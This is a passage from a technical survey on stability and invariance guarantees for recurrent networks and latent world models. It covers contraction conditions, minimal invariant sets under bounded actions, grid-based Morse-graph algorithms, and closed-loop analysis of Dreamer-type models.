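They trained this network and an ordinary GRU 30 times each on data from a simulated chemical reactor. Without a stability penalty, neither network met its condition at any point in any run.

Part of the difficulty is that their condition bounds f and 1 − f separately by the same number, although the two add up to 1. For example, if the gate is fixed at 0.73, the condition requires ‖W_h‖ to be below 0.50, but the network contracts for any value below 1.37. A condition that used the sum, as the GRU condition does, would certify more networks.

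On measurements from the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that imitates a vibrating mass on a nonlinear spring, the guarantee costs more accuracy than it did on the water tanks. The errors on the most demanding test were:

| Network | Guarantee | Error (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | no | 2.80 |
| Simplified GRU | yes | 6.88 |
| GRU | yes | 24.38 |

The figure for the unconstrained GRU comes from an earlier survey. De Carli and colleagues also chose the best of several sizes for each stable network, which gave the simplified network 64 units per layer and the stable GRU 8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition.

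Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, relax an earlier condition for LSTMs. An LSTM's state consists of a memory cell and a hidden state, and differences in one affect the other. Yoshihara and colleagues collect bounds on these effects in a 2 × 2 matrix for each layer, and the LSTM meets their condition if the eigenvalues of every matrix are below 1 in magnitude. They improve on the earlier condition by computing the bounds repeatedly. A bound on the hidden state limits the gates, which gives a tighter bound on the hidden state, which limits the gates further.

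Repeating the bounds for 20 rounds lowered the largest eigenvalue by 32% on average in 20 LSTMs with random weights, and all 20 then passed the stability test. Some of them had failed the original test even though they were stable. Repeating the bounds helped much less in LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a tank.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on how long a disturbance can affect the output. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps from the end of a disturbance until the output stays within a chosen tolerance of what it would have been without the disturbance. Their bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for every disturbance within the input limits.

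### From all sequences to finite words

Contraction turns a question about endless action sequences into one about finite words, meaning short lists of actions. Suppose that a region has diameter D and contracts by μ per step. Two runs that share their last k actions end at most μᵏD apart, whatever happened before. The number of actions that matter for a tolerance t is therefore

k = ln(D/t) / ln(1/μ), rounded up

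For μ = 0.8, D = 2 and t = 0.01, this gives 24. An analyst can start the model from any one state in the region, run every sequence of 24 actions and record the end states. From step 24 on, every state that an admissible sequence can produce lies within 0.01 of one of these end states. If a forbidden region is farther than 0.01 from all of them, no admissible sequence can enter it from step 24 on. The first 23 steps need a separate check from the model's actual starting state.

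The proof is finite but may be long. The table gives the number of words for a model with four actions and the same diameter and tolerance.

| Factor per step | Actions that matter | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 51 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.98 | 263 | 2 × 10¹⁵⁸ |

The second row would take about nine years at a million words per second. Small contracting regions take much less computation. In the upper interval of the one-unit network, the diameter is 0.162 and the contraction factor is 0.63, so the last six actions determine the state to within 0.01. If the only actions are −0.3 and 0.3, there are 64 words of that length.

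Many action sequences lead to almost the same state, so a computer doesn't have to follow all of them. After each step, it can merge states that lie within a distance δ of each other and keep only one. Each merge adds an error of at most δ, which later steps shrink, so the total error stays below δ/(1 − μ), or 0.005 for μ = 0.8 and δ = 0.001. For a model with a single hidden unit, the computer would then track at most about 2,000 states at any time instead of 10¹⁴ action sequences. With more units, the reduction depends on how much of the state space the model can reach, and it may disappear if the reachable states fill many dimensions.

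Continuous actions need one more approximation. Choose a finite grid such that every admissible action is within a distance r of a grid action, and let L be the largest change in the next state per unit of change in the action. Replacing each action by the nearest grid action adds an error of at most Lr at every step, while the map shrinks the errors from earlier steps. The total is at most

Lr + μLr + μ²Lr + … = Lr / (1 − μ)

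For the upper interval, L is 0.36 and the total error is 0.96r. The factor 0.96 is also the sensitivity of the upper fixed point at u = −0.3, because a constant error in the action shifts the fixed point by this amount. Thirty grid values between −0.3 and 0.3 give r = 0.01 and an error slightly less than 0.01. This grid gives about 730 million six-action words, which cover every sequence in the interval to within 0.02.

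### What contraction costs in memory

A model that contracts everywhere can't retain information about its starting state for long. With a contraction factor of 0.8 and a state-space diameter of 2, the largest possible difference between hidden states falls below 10⁻⁷, about the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, after 76 steps. The effects of past actions fade at the same rate. If such a model predicts events in a building, its hidden state alone can't record for long whether the agent locked a door.

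*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) makes the same point in terms of finite-state machines. Recurrent networks in general can implement any such machine, but contracting reservoir networks can't implement even the one that stores a single bit, because its state may depend on an action that occurred arbitrarily long ago.

This helps to explain the results for stable GRUs and LSTMs. The effect of a water tank's initial level fades over time, so a model loses little accuracy on tanks when the effect of its own initial state must fade too. Bonassi and colleagues expect the penalty to be harmless only when the real system is stable. Yoshihara and colleagues shortened their LSTM's recovery time by strengthening a penalty in training, but the prediction error rose. They expect this loss of accuracy to become a serious problem in tasks that depend on long-term memory.

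A contracting model can still hold a lasting memory together with a policy that chooses actions from the hidden state. At each step, the unit x′ = tanh(0.5x + u) at least halves the distance between any two runs given the same actions. With the policy u = 1.25x, it becomes x′ = tanh(1.75x), which has stable states at 0.924 and −0.924. This is consistent with the theorem because the runs at these two states receive different actions, about 1.16 and −1.16. The finite-word guarantee also holds as long as the policy respects the action limits, because the actions it chooses then form an admissible sequence.

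Contraction within separate regions avoids the loss. The one-unit network with |u| ≤ 0.3 loses only the starting position within an interval.

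## Guarantees for every action sequence in models with several attractors

The contraction theorem requires a region that every admissible action maps into itself. In the one-unit network, two such regions were easy to find by hand. Finding them in a larger model requires a systematic search, which should also work where the model doesn't contract.

### Sets that no action can leave

When actions are arbitrary, a hidden state has a whole set of possible next states:

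Φ(h) = {F(h, a) : a admissible}

For a set of states M, Φ(M) is the set of all possible next states of its members. Applying Φ k times therefore gives every state that some admissible sequence of k actions can produce from M. A closed set M is invariant if Φ(M) = M, and is a minimal invariant set if it contains no smaller invariant set.

Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues (2011) prove in *Topological Bifurcations of Minimal Invariant Sets for Set-Valued Dynamical Systems* that, in a bounded state space, every closed set that the state cannot leave under any action contains at least one minimal invariant set, and that two different minimal invariant sets never overlap. They also prove that there are finitely many minimal invariant sets if Φ(h) always contains a ball of some fixed size.

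Minimal invariant sets take over the role of attractors because, from any starting state, some action sequence brings the model arbitrarily close to one, and no action sequence takes the model out once it is inside. Such a set is always within reach because the states that the model can reach, together with their limit points, form a closed set that no action can leave, and this closed set contains a minimal invariant set. No smaller part of a minimal invariant set can confine the model, since suitable actions lead from any state in the set to the neighbourhood of any other. Control theorists study the same objects as invariant control sets. According to *Controllability near a homoclinic bifurcation* (2021), a stable equilibrium or periodic orbit of a control system grows into such a set when the controls can vary over a small range.

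Unlike an attractor, a minimal invariant set doesn't have to attract nearby states. Some actions may move a state just outside the set further away from it.

In the one-unit network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.3, the minimal invariant sets are the two contracting intervals, from 0.801 to 0.963 and from −0.963 to −0.801. Whatever the actions are, a state above 0.444, the unstable fixed point for u = −0.3, approaches the upper set, and a state below −0.444 approaches the lower one. For a state between these values, the outcome depends on the actions. A constant 0.3 leads to the upper set and a constant −0.3 to the lower one.

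### What happens when the limits widen

Let the limit on the size of u grow. The upper set extends downwards, and the region that always leads to it shrinks:

| Limit on the size of u | Minimal invariant sets | Lowest start that always leads to the upper set | Slope at the upper set's inner edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.865 to 0.953, and mirror image | just above 0.277 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.801 to 0.963, and mirror image | just above 0.444 | 0.63 |
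| 0.35 | 0.727 to 0.967, and mirror image | just above 0.570 | 0.83 |
| 0.362 | 0.655 to 0.968, and mirror image | 0.655 | 1 |
| 0.363 | −0.968 to 0.968 | none | – |

The two sets are still 1.31 apart at about 0.362. Just beyond that value, a long enough run at the lower limit moves the state from the upper set to the lower one, and a run at the upper limit moves it back. The two sets and the whole gap between them then form one minimal invariant set.

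As in Ashwin and Ceni's simulations, random actions may not reveal the merger for a very long time. With a limit of 0.372, a state at 0.924 needs 36 consecutive steps at −0.372 to fall below zero. Coin flips between −0.372 and 0.372 take about 137 billion steps on average to produce such a run.

Merging leaves the response to some sequences unchanged. For constant u = 0, for example, the network still has two stable responses, so its echo index is still 2. Having one minimal invariant set means only that some admissible sequence can switch the network between the two responses.

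Lamb and colleagues consider the case where Φ varies continuously with a parameter, such as the limit on u, and Φ(h) always contains a ball. They prove that whenever the minimal invariant sets change qualitatively, at least one of them either grows or disappears all at once. If the parameter moves in the other direction, a set that disappeared suddenly reappears at full size.

Two minimal invariant sets also can't merge by gradually moving together. If they came arbitrarily close, a state in one and a nearby state in the other would have nearly the same sets of possible next states. Each set of next states contains a ball, so the two would overlap, and any state in the overlap would belong to both minimal invariant sets, which is impossible.

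As the limits on actions widen, the number of minimal invariant sets can only stay the same or fall. If no action within the wide limits can take the model out of a set, no action within narrower limits can either, so each minimal invariant set for the wide limits contains at least one for the narrow limits.

For example, if u ranges from −r to 0.1, the upper set disappears once r passes 0.362. The lower set remains between about −0.968 and −0.901 because no allowed action is strong enough to lift the state out of it, so an agent within these limits can erase the stored bit but cannot restore it.

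Lamb and colleagues also give a necessary condition for a jump, which the table illustrates. The minimal invariant set must touch the closed set of states from which some actions, or arbitrarily small disturbances, can prevent convergence to the minimal invariant set. The distance between the upper set and this closed set is 0.357 at a limit of 0.3 and 0.157 at 0.35, and it reaches zero at 0.362.

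For models with one hidden unit, *Early-warning signals for bifurcations in random dynamical systems with bounded noise* (Kuehn, Malavolta and Rasmussen, 2018) turns this into a test of slopes. The test uses the two extreme maps, which give the smallest and largest possible next state. If both maps have slopes of absolute value below 1 at both ends of a minimal invariant interval, the interval changes continuously. The paper proposes estimating these slopes from recorded data to warn of an approaching jump, since the critical value is always 1. The warning works in only one direction. If the limit on u falls from 0.4 towards 0.362, there is no warning, because the slopes at the ends of the merged set stay near 0.11 until the set splits.

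Their example changes the map while keeping the size of the disturbance fixed. The one-unit network behaves the same way. With |u| ≤ 0.3, its two sets merge if the recurrent weight falls from 1.75 to about 1.65. Further training could therefore remove a guarantee even if the action limits stay the same.

### The assumption about balls

The requirement that Φ(h) contain a ball is essential. With the action fixed at 0, the one-unit network's two stable fixed points move together as its weight falls to 1, where they meet smoothly at zero. If the action can vary by only 0.01 in either direction, the two sets instead merge at a weight of about 1.06, while still 0.48 apart.

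World models usually violate this assumption. If a model has a finite list of actions, Φ(h) is a finite set of points. If it has six continuous action components and 8,192 hidden units, the states reachable in k steps form a set of at most 6k dimensions, so it can't contain a ball before step 1,366.

An analyst can satisfy the assumption by adding an arbitrary disturbance of size up to ε at every step. If the model can't leave a region even with the disturbance, it can't leave without it either. But the disturbance can also push the model out of a region it would otherwise never leave, so two regions may appear to have merged when the undisturbed model still keeps them apart.

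### Why constant extremes are not enough

In the one-unit network, checking the constant actions −r and r is enough to cover every action sequence within those limits, because a higher state or a higher action always gives a higher next state. The same argument works for a network h′ = tanh(Wh + u) if W has no negative entries. Every rollout then stays between two rollouts from the same starting state, one with all inputs at their lower limits and the other with all inputs at their upper limits. Trained networks normally have recurrent weights of both signs, so the argument fails for them.

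The network x′ = tanh(−1.75x + u) has a negative weight on x, so it reverses the order of states at every step. When |u| ≤ 0.3, it has one minimal invariant set, made of the intervals from −0.963 to −0.801 and from 0.801 to 0.963. The state alternates between the two intervals, so the network can store a bit in whether the state is positive at even steps or at odd steps.

Under constant actions, this alternation persists for every u between −1.93 and 1.93. But an alternating action can push the state towards zero at every step. Multiplying the state by −1 at every second step turns the network into the original one with every second action reversed, so the limit for varying actions is again 0.362. Actions of ±0.372 in the right order flip the stored bit after about 36 steps. Testing only constant actions would therefore overestimate the limit by a factor of about five.

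Kuehn and colleagues treat a similar case, the map −x² + α with a bounded disturbance, where a single interval splits into two that map into each other. The endpoints of these intervals are fixed points of the map with the disturbance at one extreme followed by the map with it at the other. The same difficulty arises in Ashwin and Ceni's examples, where alternating two actions creates attractors that neither action has alone.

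With several hidden units, the action that pushes the state furthest out of a region depends on which way the region's boundary faces at that point. Kourliouros, Lamb and colleagues track each boundary point together with its outward direction in *Persistence of Minimal Invariant Sets for Certain Set-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2023). Their boundary map applies the model, updates the direction and moves the point outwards by the size of the disturbance. If the boundary is smooth and attracts nearby point-and-direction pairs strongly enough, the minimal invariant set survives small changes in the model. The method needs an invertible model and a disturbance of equal size in all directions, and actions rarely produce such a disturbance. Kourliouros and colleagues describe singularities of these boundaries as a formidable problem even in two dimensions.

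### The grid algorithm

A computer can avoid the geometry of boundaries by working with boxes. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, set out the procedure for a robot with a fixed controller. For arbitrary actions, it becomes:

1. Divide the state space into boxes.
2. For each box, bound the next states over all states in the box and all admissible actions. Draw an arrow to every box that this range touches.
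3. Group boxes that can reach each other along the arrows. A group is recurrent if it has at least one arrow inside it, which may be an arrow from a box to itself.
4. Keep only the recurrent groups and record which can reach which.

The result is a Morse graph, which has no cycles because two groups that could reach each other would form a single group. The groups with no outgoing arrows are the candidates for minimal invariant sets.

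Step 2 is simple for a network h′ = tanh(Wh + Va + b). Let the box extend ρ_j on either side of its centre for unit j, and let action component k vary by up to r_k around a central value. The input to unit i then differs from its central value by at most

Σ_j |W_ij| ρ_j + Σ_k |V_ik| r_k

and tanh of the two extreme inputs gives the exact range of that unit. The units may not all reach their extremes together, so the box formed by these ranges can be larger than the true set of next states. Bounds for a GRU are looser still if the calculation treats its gates and proposed state as independent. For a finite list of actions, the analyst computes one range per action and draws all the arrows.

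Five boxes are enough for the one-unit network with |u| ≤ 0.3:

| Box | Possible next states | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| A: −1 to −0.6 | −0.967 to −0.635 | A |
| B: −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.874 to −0.050 | A, B, C |
| C: −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.572 to 0.572 | B, C, D |
| D: 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.050 to 0.874 | C, D, E |
| E: 0.6 to 1 | 0.635 to 0.967 | E |

B, C and D can reach each other, so they form one recurrent group. Arrows lead from this group to A and E, but none lead out of A or E. This proves that a state above 0.6 stays above 0.6 under every allowed sequence, and the proof takes only five pairs of evaluations.

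The number of boxes affects how wide the limits can be before the graph stops showing two separate regions. The true value is 0.3622.

| Number of equal boxes | Two regions up to a limit of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.326 |
| 5 | 0.357 |
| 6 | 0.3619 |

Six boxes do so well because one of their edges, at 0.667, is close to the merging point at 0.655. Ten boxes do no better than five because the nearest edge is at 0.6 in both cases. Splitting existing boxes never makes the answer worse if the bounds tighten accordingly.

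All of this depends on true bounds in step 2. *Provably convergent implementations of the subdivision algorithm* (2017) calls the common practice of following sample points from each box instead potentially dangerous, because invariant sets can be extremely sensitive to the resulting errors. In the one-unit network with six boxes and a limit of 0.363, the state can leave the top box, but fewer than two in a million randomly chosen pairs of state and action make it do so. An analyst who tried a thousand pairs would almost certainly miss the arrow out of that box and report two separate regions, when the true minimal invariant set covers both. Testing the corners of each box would catch this case, but only because the map preserves order.

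### Which conclusions survive coarse boxes

If the bounds are valid, the absence of a path from box P to box Q proves that no admissible action sequence can take the model from P to Q, however large the boxes are. The model cannot leave a collection of boxes with no outgoing arrows, and any such collection contains at least one minimal invariant set. The number of recurrent groups without outgoing arrows is therefore a lower bound on the number of minimal invariant sets. The state can stay only briefly in a box outside every recurrent group, because a path that leaves such a box never returns.

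A path of arrows does not prove that a real action sequence can follow it, because an arrow means only that the bounds could not exclude a transition. With five boxes and a limit of 0.36, arrows lead from E to A, although no real sequence within this limit gets from E to A. Using six boxes removes the false path. *On the structure of uniformly hyperbolic chain control sets* (2015) studies chain control sets, a variant of control sets whose definition allows arbitrarily small jumps along a trajectory. A coarse grid has a similar effect, but with jumps of finite size, so it tends to merge regions too early.

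A recurrent group may also be an artefact of the box width. With ten boxes and a limit of 0.3, the one-unit network's box from 0.6 to 0.8 has an arrow to itself, even though every state in it eventually rises above 0.8. Such an arrow remains until the boxes near 0.8 are narrower than about 0.0008, because the lowest action moves the state very slowly there.

The Conley index can sometimes distinguish real recurrence from an artefact. It summarises algebraically how the map acts on the connected pieces and holes of a region, relative to the part through which states leave. A Morse graph with an index on each node is called a Conley–Morse graph. *Characterizing High-Dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) explains that a nontrivial index proves that the region contains an invariant set of the map. If the index is trivial,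 the region may or may not contain one, and the analyst has to refine the boxes.

These index results concern one continuous map without actions, but they also apply when a fixed policy chooses admissible actions continuously from the hidden state. A graph that covers all admissible actions also covers the map that results from any such policy, including a constant action. Each trapping collection of boxes therefore contains an attractor under every such policy.

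### Limits on the order and rate of actions

So far, the admissible set has been the same at every step. Other rules, such as "never press the button twice in a row", restrict the order of actions. Many of these rules can be represented by an automaton. This is a finite diagram whose nodes record what matters about past actions and whose arrows are labeled with the actions allowed next. The grid algorithm then works on pairs of a box and an automaton node, and it draws arrows from each pair only for the actions allowed at that node.

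*Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers, 2017) studies such rules for linear systems with disturbances. Even when the system is stable under every permitted sequence, there may be no single set that every action maps into itself. But there is always an invariant multi-set, which assigns one set to each automaton node so that every permitted action maps the current node's set into the next node's set.

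The one-unit network gives a nonlinear example. Suppose the actions are 0 and −0.5. Without further rules, repeating −0.5 erases a positive state, and the only minimal invariant set is the lower one. Now require at least one 0 after every −0.5. The automaton needs two nodes, and the positive memory survives in two different sets:

| Last action | Allowed next | Set of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or −0.5 | 0.875 to 0.924 |
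| −0.5 | 0 | 0.775 to 0.807 |

The action −0.5 takes the first set into the second, and 0 takes either set into the first. The memory also survives if −0.5 may occur twice in a row before each 0, but three in a row can erase it. Without the rule, a guarantee would have to exclude −0.5 altogether.

A limit on how fast a continuous action can change can be represented by pairing each box with a range of values for the last action. Arrows then lead only to pairs whose actions are close enough to the last one. Such a limit can rule out rate-induced tipping. In Kiers's example of a sliding map, changes of at most 0.2 per step kept the state in its basin. The limit doesn't help if the action can move past a fold and stay there, however slowly it changes.

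### Costs and examples

An automaton multiplies the number of boxes by its number of nodes. Recording the last action requires more boxes, because each action component adds a dimension to the grid and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 256 intervals per dimension, three dimensions need 17 million boxes and six need 280 trillion.

Dellnitz, Klus and Ziessler (2016), in *A Set-Oriented Numerical Approach for Dynamical Systems with Parameter Uncertainty*, reduce the computation by refining boxes only where necessary. Their systems have an uncertain parameter instead of an action, but the mathematics is the same because they apply the full set of possible parameter values at every step. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the boxes and discards those that no box maps into. The remaining boxes approximate the set of states that can still occur after arbitrarily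 many steps.

The amount of computation then depends mainly on the dimension of this remaining set rather than that of the full state space. In their experience, the method is practical up to three dimensions and very slow above four. It uses test points and a finite list of parameter values, so it does not give a proof. Separate memories can also be impossible to distinguish from the remaining set alone. For the one-unit network with |u| ≤ 0.3, this set is the whole interval from −0.963 to 0.963, and the two minimal invariant sets inside it can be identified only from the arrows between boxes.

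The examples closest to learned models come from robotics. *Morse Graphs* (2022) applies the grid method directly to a robot's state space and describes the dynamics up to the resolution of the grid. Vieira and colleagues report that, for a pendulum with a controller that holds it upright, this method recovered 97% of the region from which the controller succeeds, using 120,000 simulation steps. A neural-network method recovered 98% but needed 667 million steps.

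For larger robots, Vieira and colleagues train an encoder that compresses the state and a model of how the compressed state changes, then build the Morse graph in the compressed space. For a humanoid robot with a 67-dimensional state, two latent dimensions were enough for the graph to separate initial states that lead to the desired outcome from those that don't. But the controller is fixed, so each state has only one next state. The method also ignores latent boxes that neither contain encoded data nor border a box that does. A planner that tried other actions could lead the model into the ignored boxes.

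### Learned latent dynamics and the encoder

Bailon and colleagues ask when a conclusion about a learned latent model g also holds for the real system f. Their encoder E must be a continuous function of the full system state, but several states may share one code. Let N be a region that g maps strictly into its own interior, and let τ be the distance by which the next states could shift in any direction without leaving N. The theorem requires the one-step error

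d(g(E(x)), E(f(x)))

to stay below τ, with a margin, for every real state x whose code lies in N. The encoded next state is then still inside N, so the real system can't leave the set of states with codes in N.

Checking this error over all states is usually intractable, as Bailon and colleagues acknowledge. They sampled it instead, for two versions of a standard population model, a model of red coral and the Chafee–Infante equation, which describes how a material separates into two phases:

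| System | Latent dimensions | Largest errors found | Errors the regions can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model, 3 variables (fine grid) | 2 | 0.23 to 1.07 | 0.0004 to 0.0005 |
| Population model, 10 variables | 2 | 0.053 to 0.068 | 0.00005 |
| Red coral, 13 variables | 1 | 0.054 to 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Chafee–Infante, 64 variables | 1 | 6.1 to 6.6 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Chafee–Infante, 64 variables | 2 | 0.016 to 0.035 | 0.040 to 0.043 |
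| Chafee–Infante, 64 variables | 3 | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.023 to 0.024 |

Only the last two rows are consistent with the theorem's condition. Even these rows don't prove that the condition holds, because sampling can underestimate the largest error and overestimate how much error a region can absorb. The software also bounds each box's next states using the box's corners plus a layer of neighbouring boxes, a method Bailon and colleagues call heuristic.

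The graphs were still often right. In the Chafee–Infante equation, the three-dimensional models predicted the wrong final pattern for only 0.07% of initial conditions on average, though they left 40% undecided. But in the three-variable population model, the fine grid showed a third attractor that did not appear in a direct computation on the original system. The grid's boxes were less than a thousandth of a unit wide, far smaller than the model's errors, and doubling their width in one direction removed the extra attractor. Boxes much smaller than a latent model's error can therefore show details of the model that the original system doesn't have.

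The paper does not cover inputs or actions. Its argument extends to them directly if every admissible action maps N into itself with a margin of τ, and the one-step error stays below τ for every state and admissible action. Then no sequence of admissible actions could take the real system out of the set of states with codes in N. The error bound would have to hold even for admissible actions that rarely or never occur in the training data.

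## Applying the analysis to latent world models

The fixed-point methods and the guarantees assume a deterministic map F(h, a) and a known set of actions. A Dreamer-type model instead samples a latent at every step, updates its state differently when an observation is available, and usually gets its actions from a policy. How an analyst handles these three features can change the results.

### Replacing the sampled latent

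Replacing the sampled latent z with the mean or mode of its distribution turns an imagined rollout of an RSSM into a deterministic map. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the mean. The two are the same for a Gaussian latent, but for a categorical latent the mean is the vector of class probabilities and the mode is the single most likely class.

A one-unit model shows how much the choice can matter:

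x′ = tanh(0.5x + 0.5z + u)

Let z be 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) and −1 otherwise, so that its mean is tanh(2x) and its mode is the sign of x. Replacing z with either its mean or its mode makes the model deterministic. At u = 0, both versions have two stable fixed points, at ±0.629 with the mean and ±0.688 with the mode. As u falls, the upper fixed point vanishes at u = −0.112 with the mean but only at u = −0.5 with the mode.

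Using the mode makes the map discontinuous. At u = 0, the next state drops by 0.92 as x falls below zero, because z jumps from 1 to −1. The upper fixed point disappears when it reaches this jump. The map's slope there is 0.5, so watching for an eigenvalue of 1 would give no warning. Brouwer's theorem and the sign test for missing fixed points don't apply, since both require a continuous map. If the weight on z is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the mode version has no fixed point at u = 0, and the state alternates between 0.325 and −0.325.

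Using the mean of z avoids the jumps, but it gives the network a mixture of classes that sampling never produces. If z encodes whether a door is open or closed, its mean can correspond to a half-open door.

Neither deterministic version describes the sampled model well in this example. At x = 0.688 and u = 0, z is −1 with probability 6%, and one such draw takes the state to −0.155. The sampled model therefore soon loses a bit that both deterministic versions store indefinitely.

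A guarantee can cover the mean, the mode and every possible sample if the analyst treats z as another input that may take any of its values at each step. Suppose a weaker latent feeds the earlier one-unit network:

x′ = tanh(1.75x + 0.1z + u)

The latent shifts the input by at most 0.1 in either direction, so the stored bit is safe if |u| + 0.1 stays below the fold at 0.362. This lowers the limit on the action size |u| from 0.362 to 0.262.

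Larger latents have too many values to list. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) analyses a categorical model with 32 latent variables of 32 classes each, which makes about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations. The analyst can instead bound the latent's total effect on each unit. A Gaussian latent is unbounded, so a guarantee has to allow for a small probability of failure. The paper's Gaussian model has 30 latent variables, and the probability that any of them falls more than six standard deviations from its mean during a 50-step rollout is at most about three in a million.

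### Rollouts with and without observations

Berger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollout. In an open-loop rollout, the model predicts from a fixed list of actions. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy chooses each action from the current latent state. In a posterior-informed rollout, the model corrects its latent state with an observation at every step and predicts only one step ahead.

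The constant-action map describes open-loop imagination. When an observation o is available, the update becomes

h′ = f(h, q(h, o), a)

where q(h, o) stands for the corrected latent. A fixed point now requires a constant observation as well as a constant action, and a state at rest in imagination may start to move when an observation arrives.

The observations also depend on earlier actions, so the network's stability alone doesn't determine whether the whole system is stable. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, show this with a recurrent network that learns to steer a mass towards a target. Early in training, the recurrent weights have hardly changed, and a linear analysis can set them to zero. The network alone then retains nothing of its state after one step. But the network and mass together have eigenvalues 1 ± √σ, where σ measures the overlap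 between the network's input and output weights. If σ is −0.04, these eigenvalues have an absolute value of 1.02, so the mass swings farther and farther from the target. Ger and Barak's network is a controller, but the same reasoning applies to a world model that receives observations.

### When a policy chooses the action

Let a policy p choose the action a = p(h). A closed-loop rollout then follows

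h′ = F(h, p(h))

At a fixed point h*, the policy always chooses the same action, a* = p(h*), so h* = F(h*, a*). Every closed-loop fixed point therefore lies on a constant-action branch. An analyst who has all the branches can find the closed-loop fixed points by checking which points (h, a) on them satisfy p(h) = a.

The stability can differ, however. A small displacement d changes the next state by F_h d directly, where F_h is the Jacobian under a constant action. It also changes the action by p_h d, which changes the next state by a further F_a p_h d. The closed-loop Jacobian is therefore

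F_h + F_a p_h

For example, the map x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) with the policy u = −x, clipped to ±0.3, has five closed-loop fixed points. One is zero, and the other four are two pairs of equal size and opposite sign.

| Fixed point | Action | Slope with the action held constant | Slope with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.801 | −0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.444 | −0.3 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

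The policy stabilises the fixed point at zero, and every state within 0.444 of zero now converges to it. This convergence depends on the policy, since with u = x, cut off at the same limits, those states move away from zero towards the ends of the range. A state above 0.801 stays above 0.801 for every action between −0.3 and 0.3, and therefore under both policies.

A proof for one policy generally covers each state only with the action that policy chooses there. A different policy, which further training can produce, pairs the same states with other actions. A policy that chooses among discrete actions also makes the closed-loop map discontinuous wherever its choice changes.

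*Koopman Dreamer* (2026) builds its latent dynamics around a linear part whose largest eigenvalue it controls, but the policy can still make the closed loop unstable. In a linear model h′ = Kh + Ba with policy a = p(h), the closed-loop Jacobian is K + Bp_h, which can have an eigenvalue above 1 even when K doesn't.

Prediction quality also does not carry over from one policy to another. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents on the video game Pong, froze their world models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. In the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21, DreamerV3's original policy scored −5.5 and its new one −20.9, while STORM's original policy scored 18.7 and its new one −21. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for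 STORM. In Pong, the models produced visually consistent rollouts under their original policies, but under an independently trained policy, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason. The comparison uses one training run per agent.

### Attraction towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues came closest to observing an attractor in a Dreamer-type model. They trained RSSMs with Gaussian and categorical latents on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states. Rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards regions that the training data covered well. Disagreement among auxiliary prediction networks, a common measure of uncertainty, quickly fell to the level for familiar starting states. Meanwhile, the error in predicted body positions grew, and the models predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned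 in the simulator.

A trained policy chose the actions in these rollouts, so any attractor belongs to the closed-loop map and might not exist under a constant action. Some attraction would be correct, since a good running policy also brings a real robot back to its usual gait. The growing errors show that the models didn't follow the true dynamics, but they don't separate the model's effect from the policy's. Rollouts with constant actions from the same starting states would help separate the two.

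Berger and colleagues identified the attraction from two-dimensional plots of average movements and described it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. They didn't compute fixed points or eigenvalues. For the plots, they replaced the Gaussian latent with its mean and the categorical latent with its mode, but the rollouts were still random.

### How well the latent dynamics match the environment

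Even a correct list of a model's fixed points may describe the environment poorly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple mechanical tasks. They gave each model recorded sequences of random actions and compared its predicted latents with those it computed from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions became poor after a few steps. Models that received images represented velocities much less accurately than models that received the physical state. This matters for fixed points because a pendulum at rest and one swinging through the same angle differ only in velocity.

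In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum, five in each of seven settings. They compared the models' predictions with those of simpler methods, such as looking up the most similar stored state. The models did significantly better in two of the seven settings at 5 steps, in six at 10 steps and in none at 25.

They then changed the latent state and compared each model's response with that of a simulated pendulum. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was larger than the true response in every setting, so predicting no response would have been more accurate. A Jacobian measures the response to such a change, so its eigenvalues may not describe the pendulum. But the test used states outside the training data and a linear readout of the latent, and the models may do better on familiar states.

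The encoder can also leave out an unstable direction. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, by Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the next latent without reconstructing the image. They prove that, for linear systems, a standard training objective can reach its minimum even when the encoder discards every unstable direction.

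Suppose one coordinate of a real system grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and another halves at each step. If the encoder keeps only the second coordinate, the latent model can predict the latent state perfectly, and it contracts. The coordinate the encoder discards grows 38-fold in 20 steps. A guarantee about the latent state would be true but would not cover this growth.

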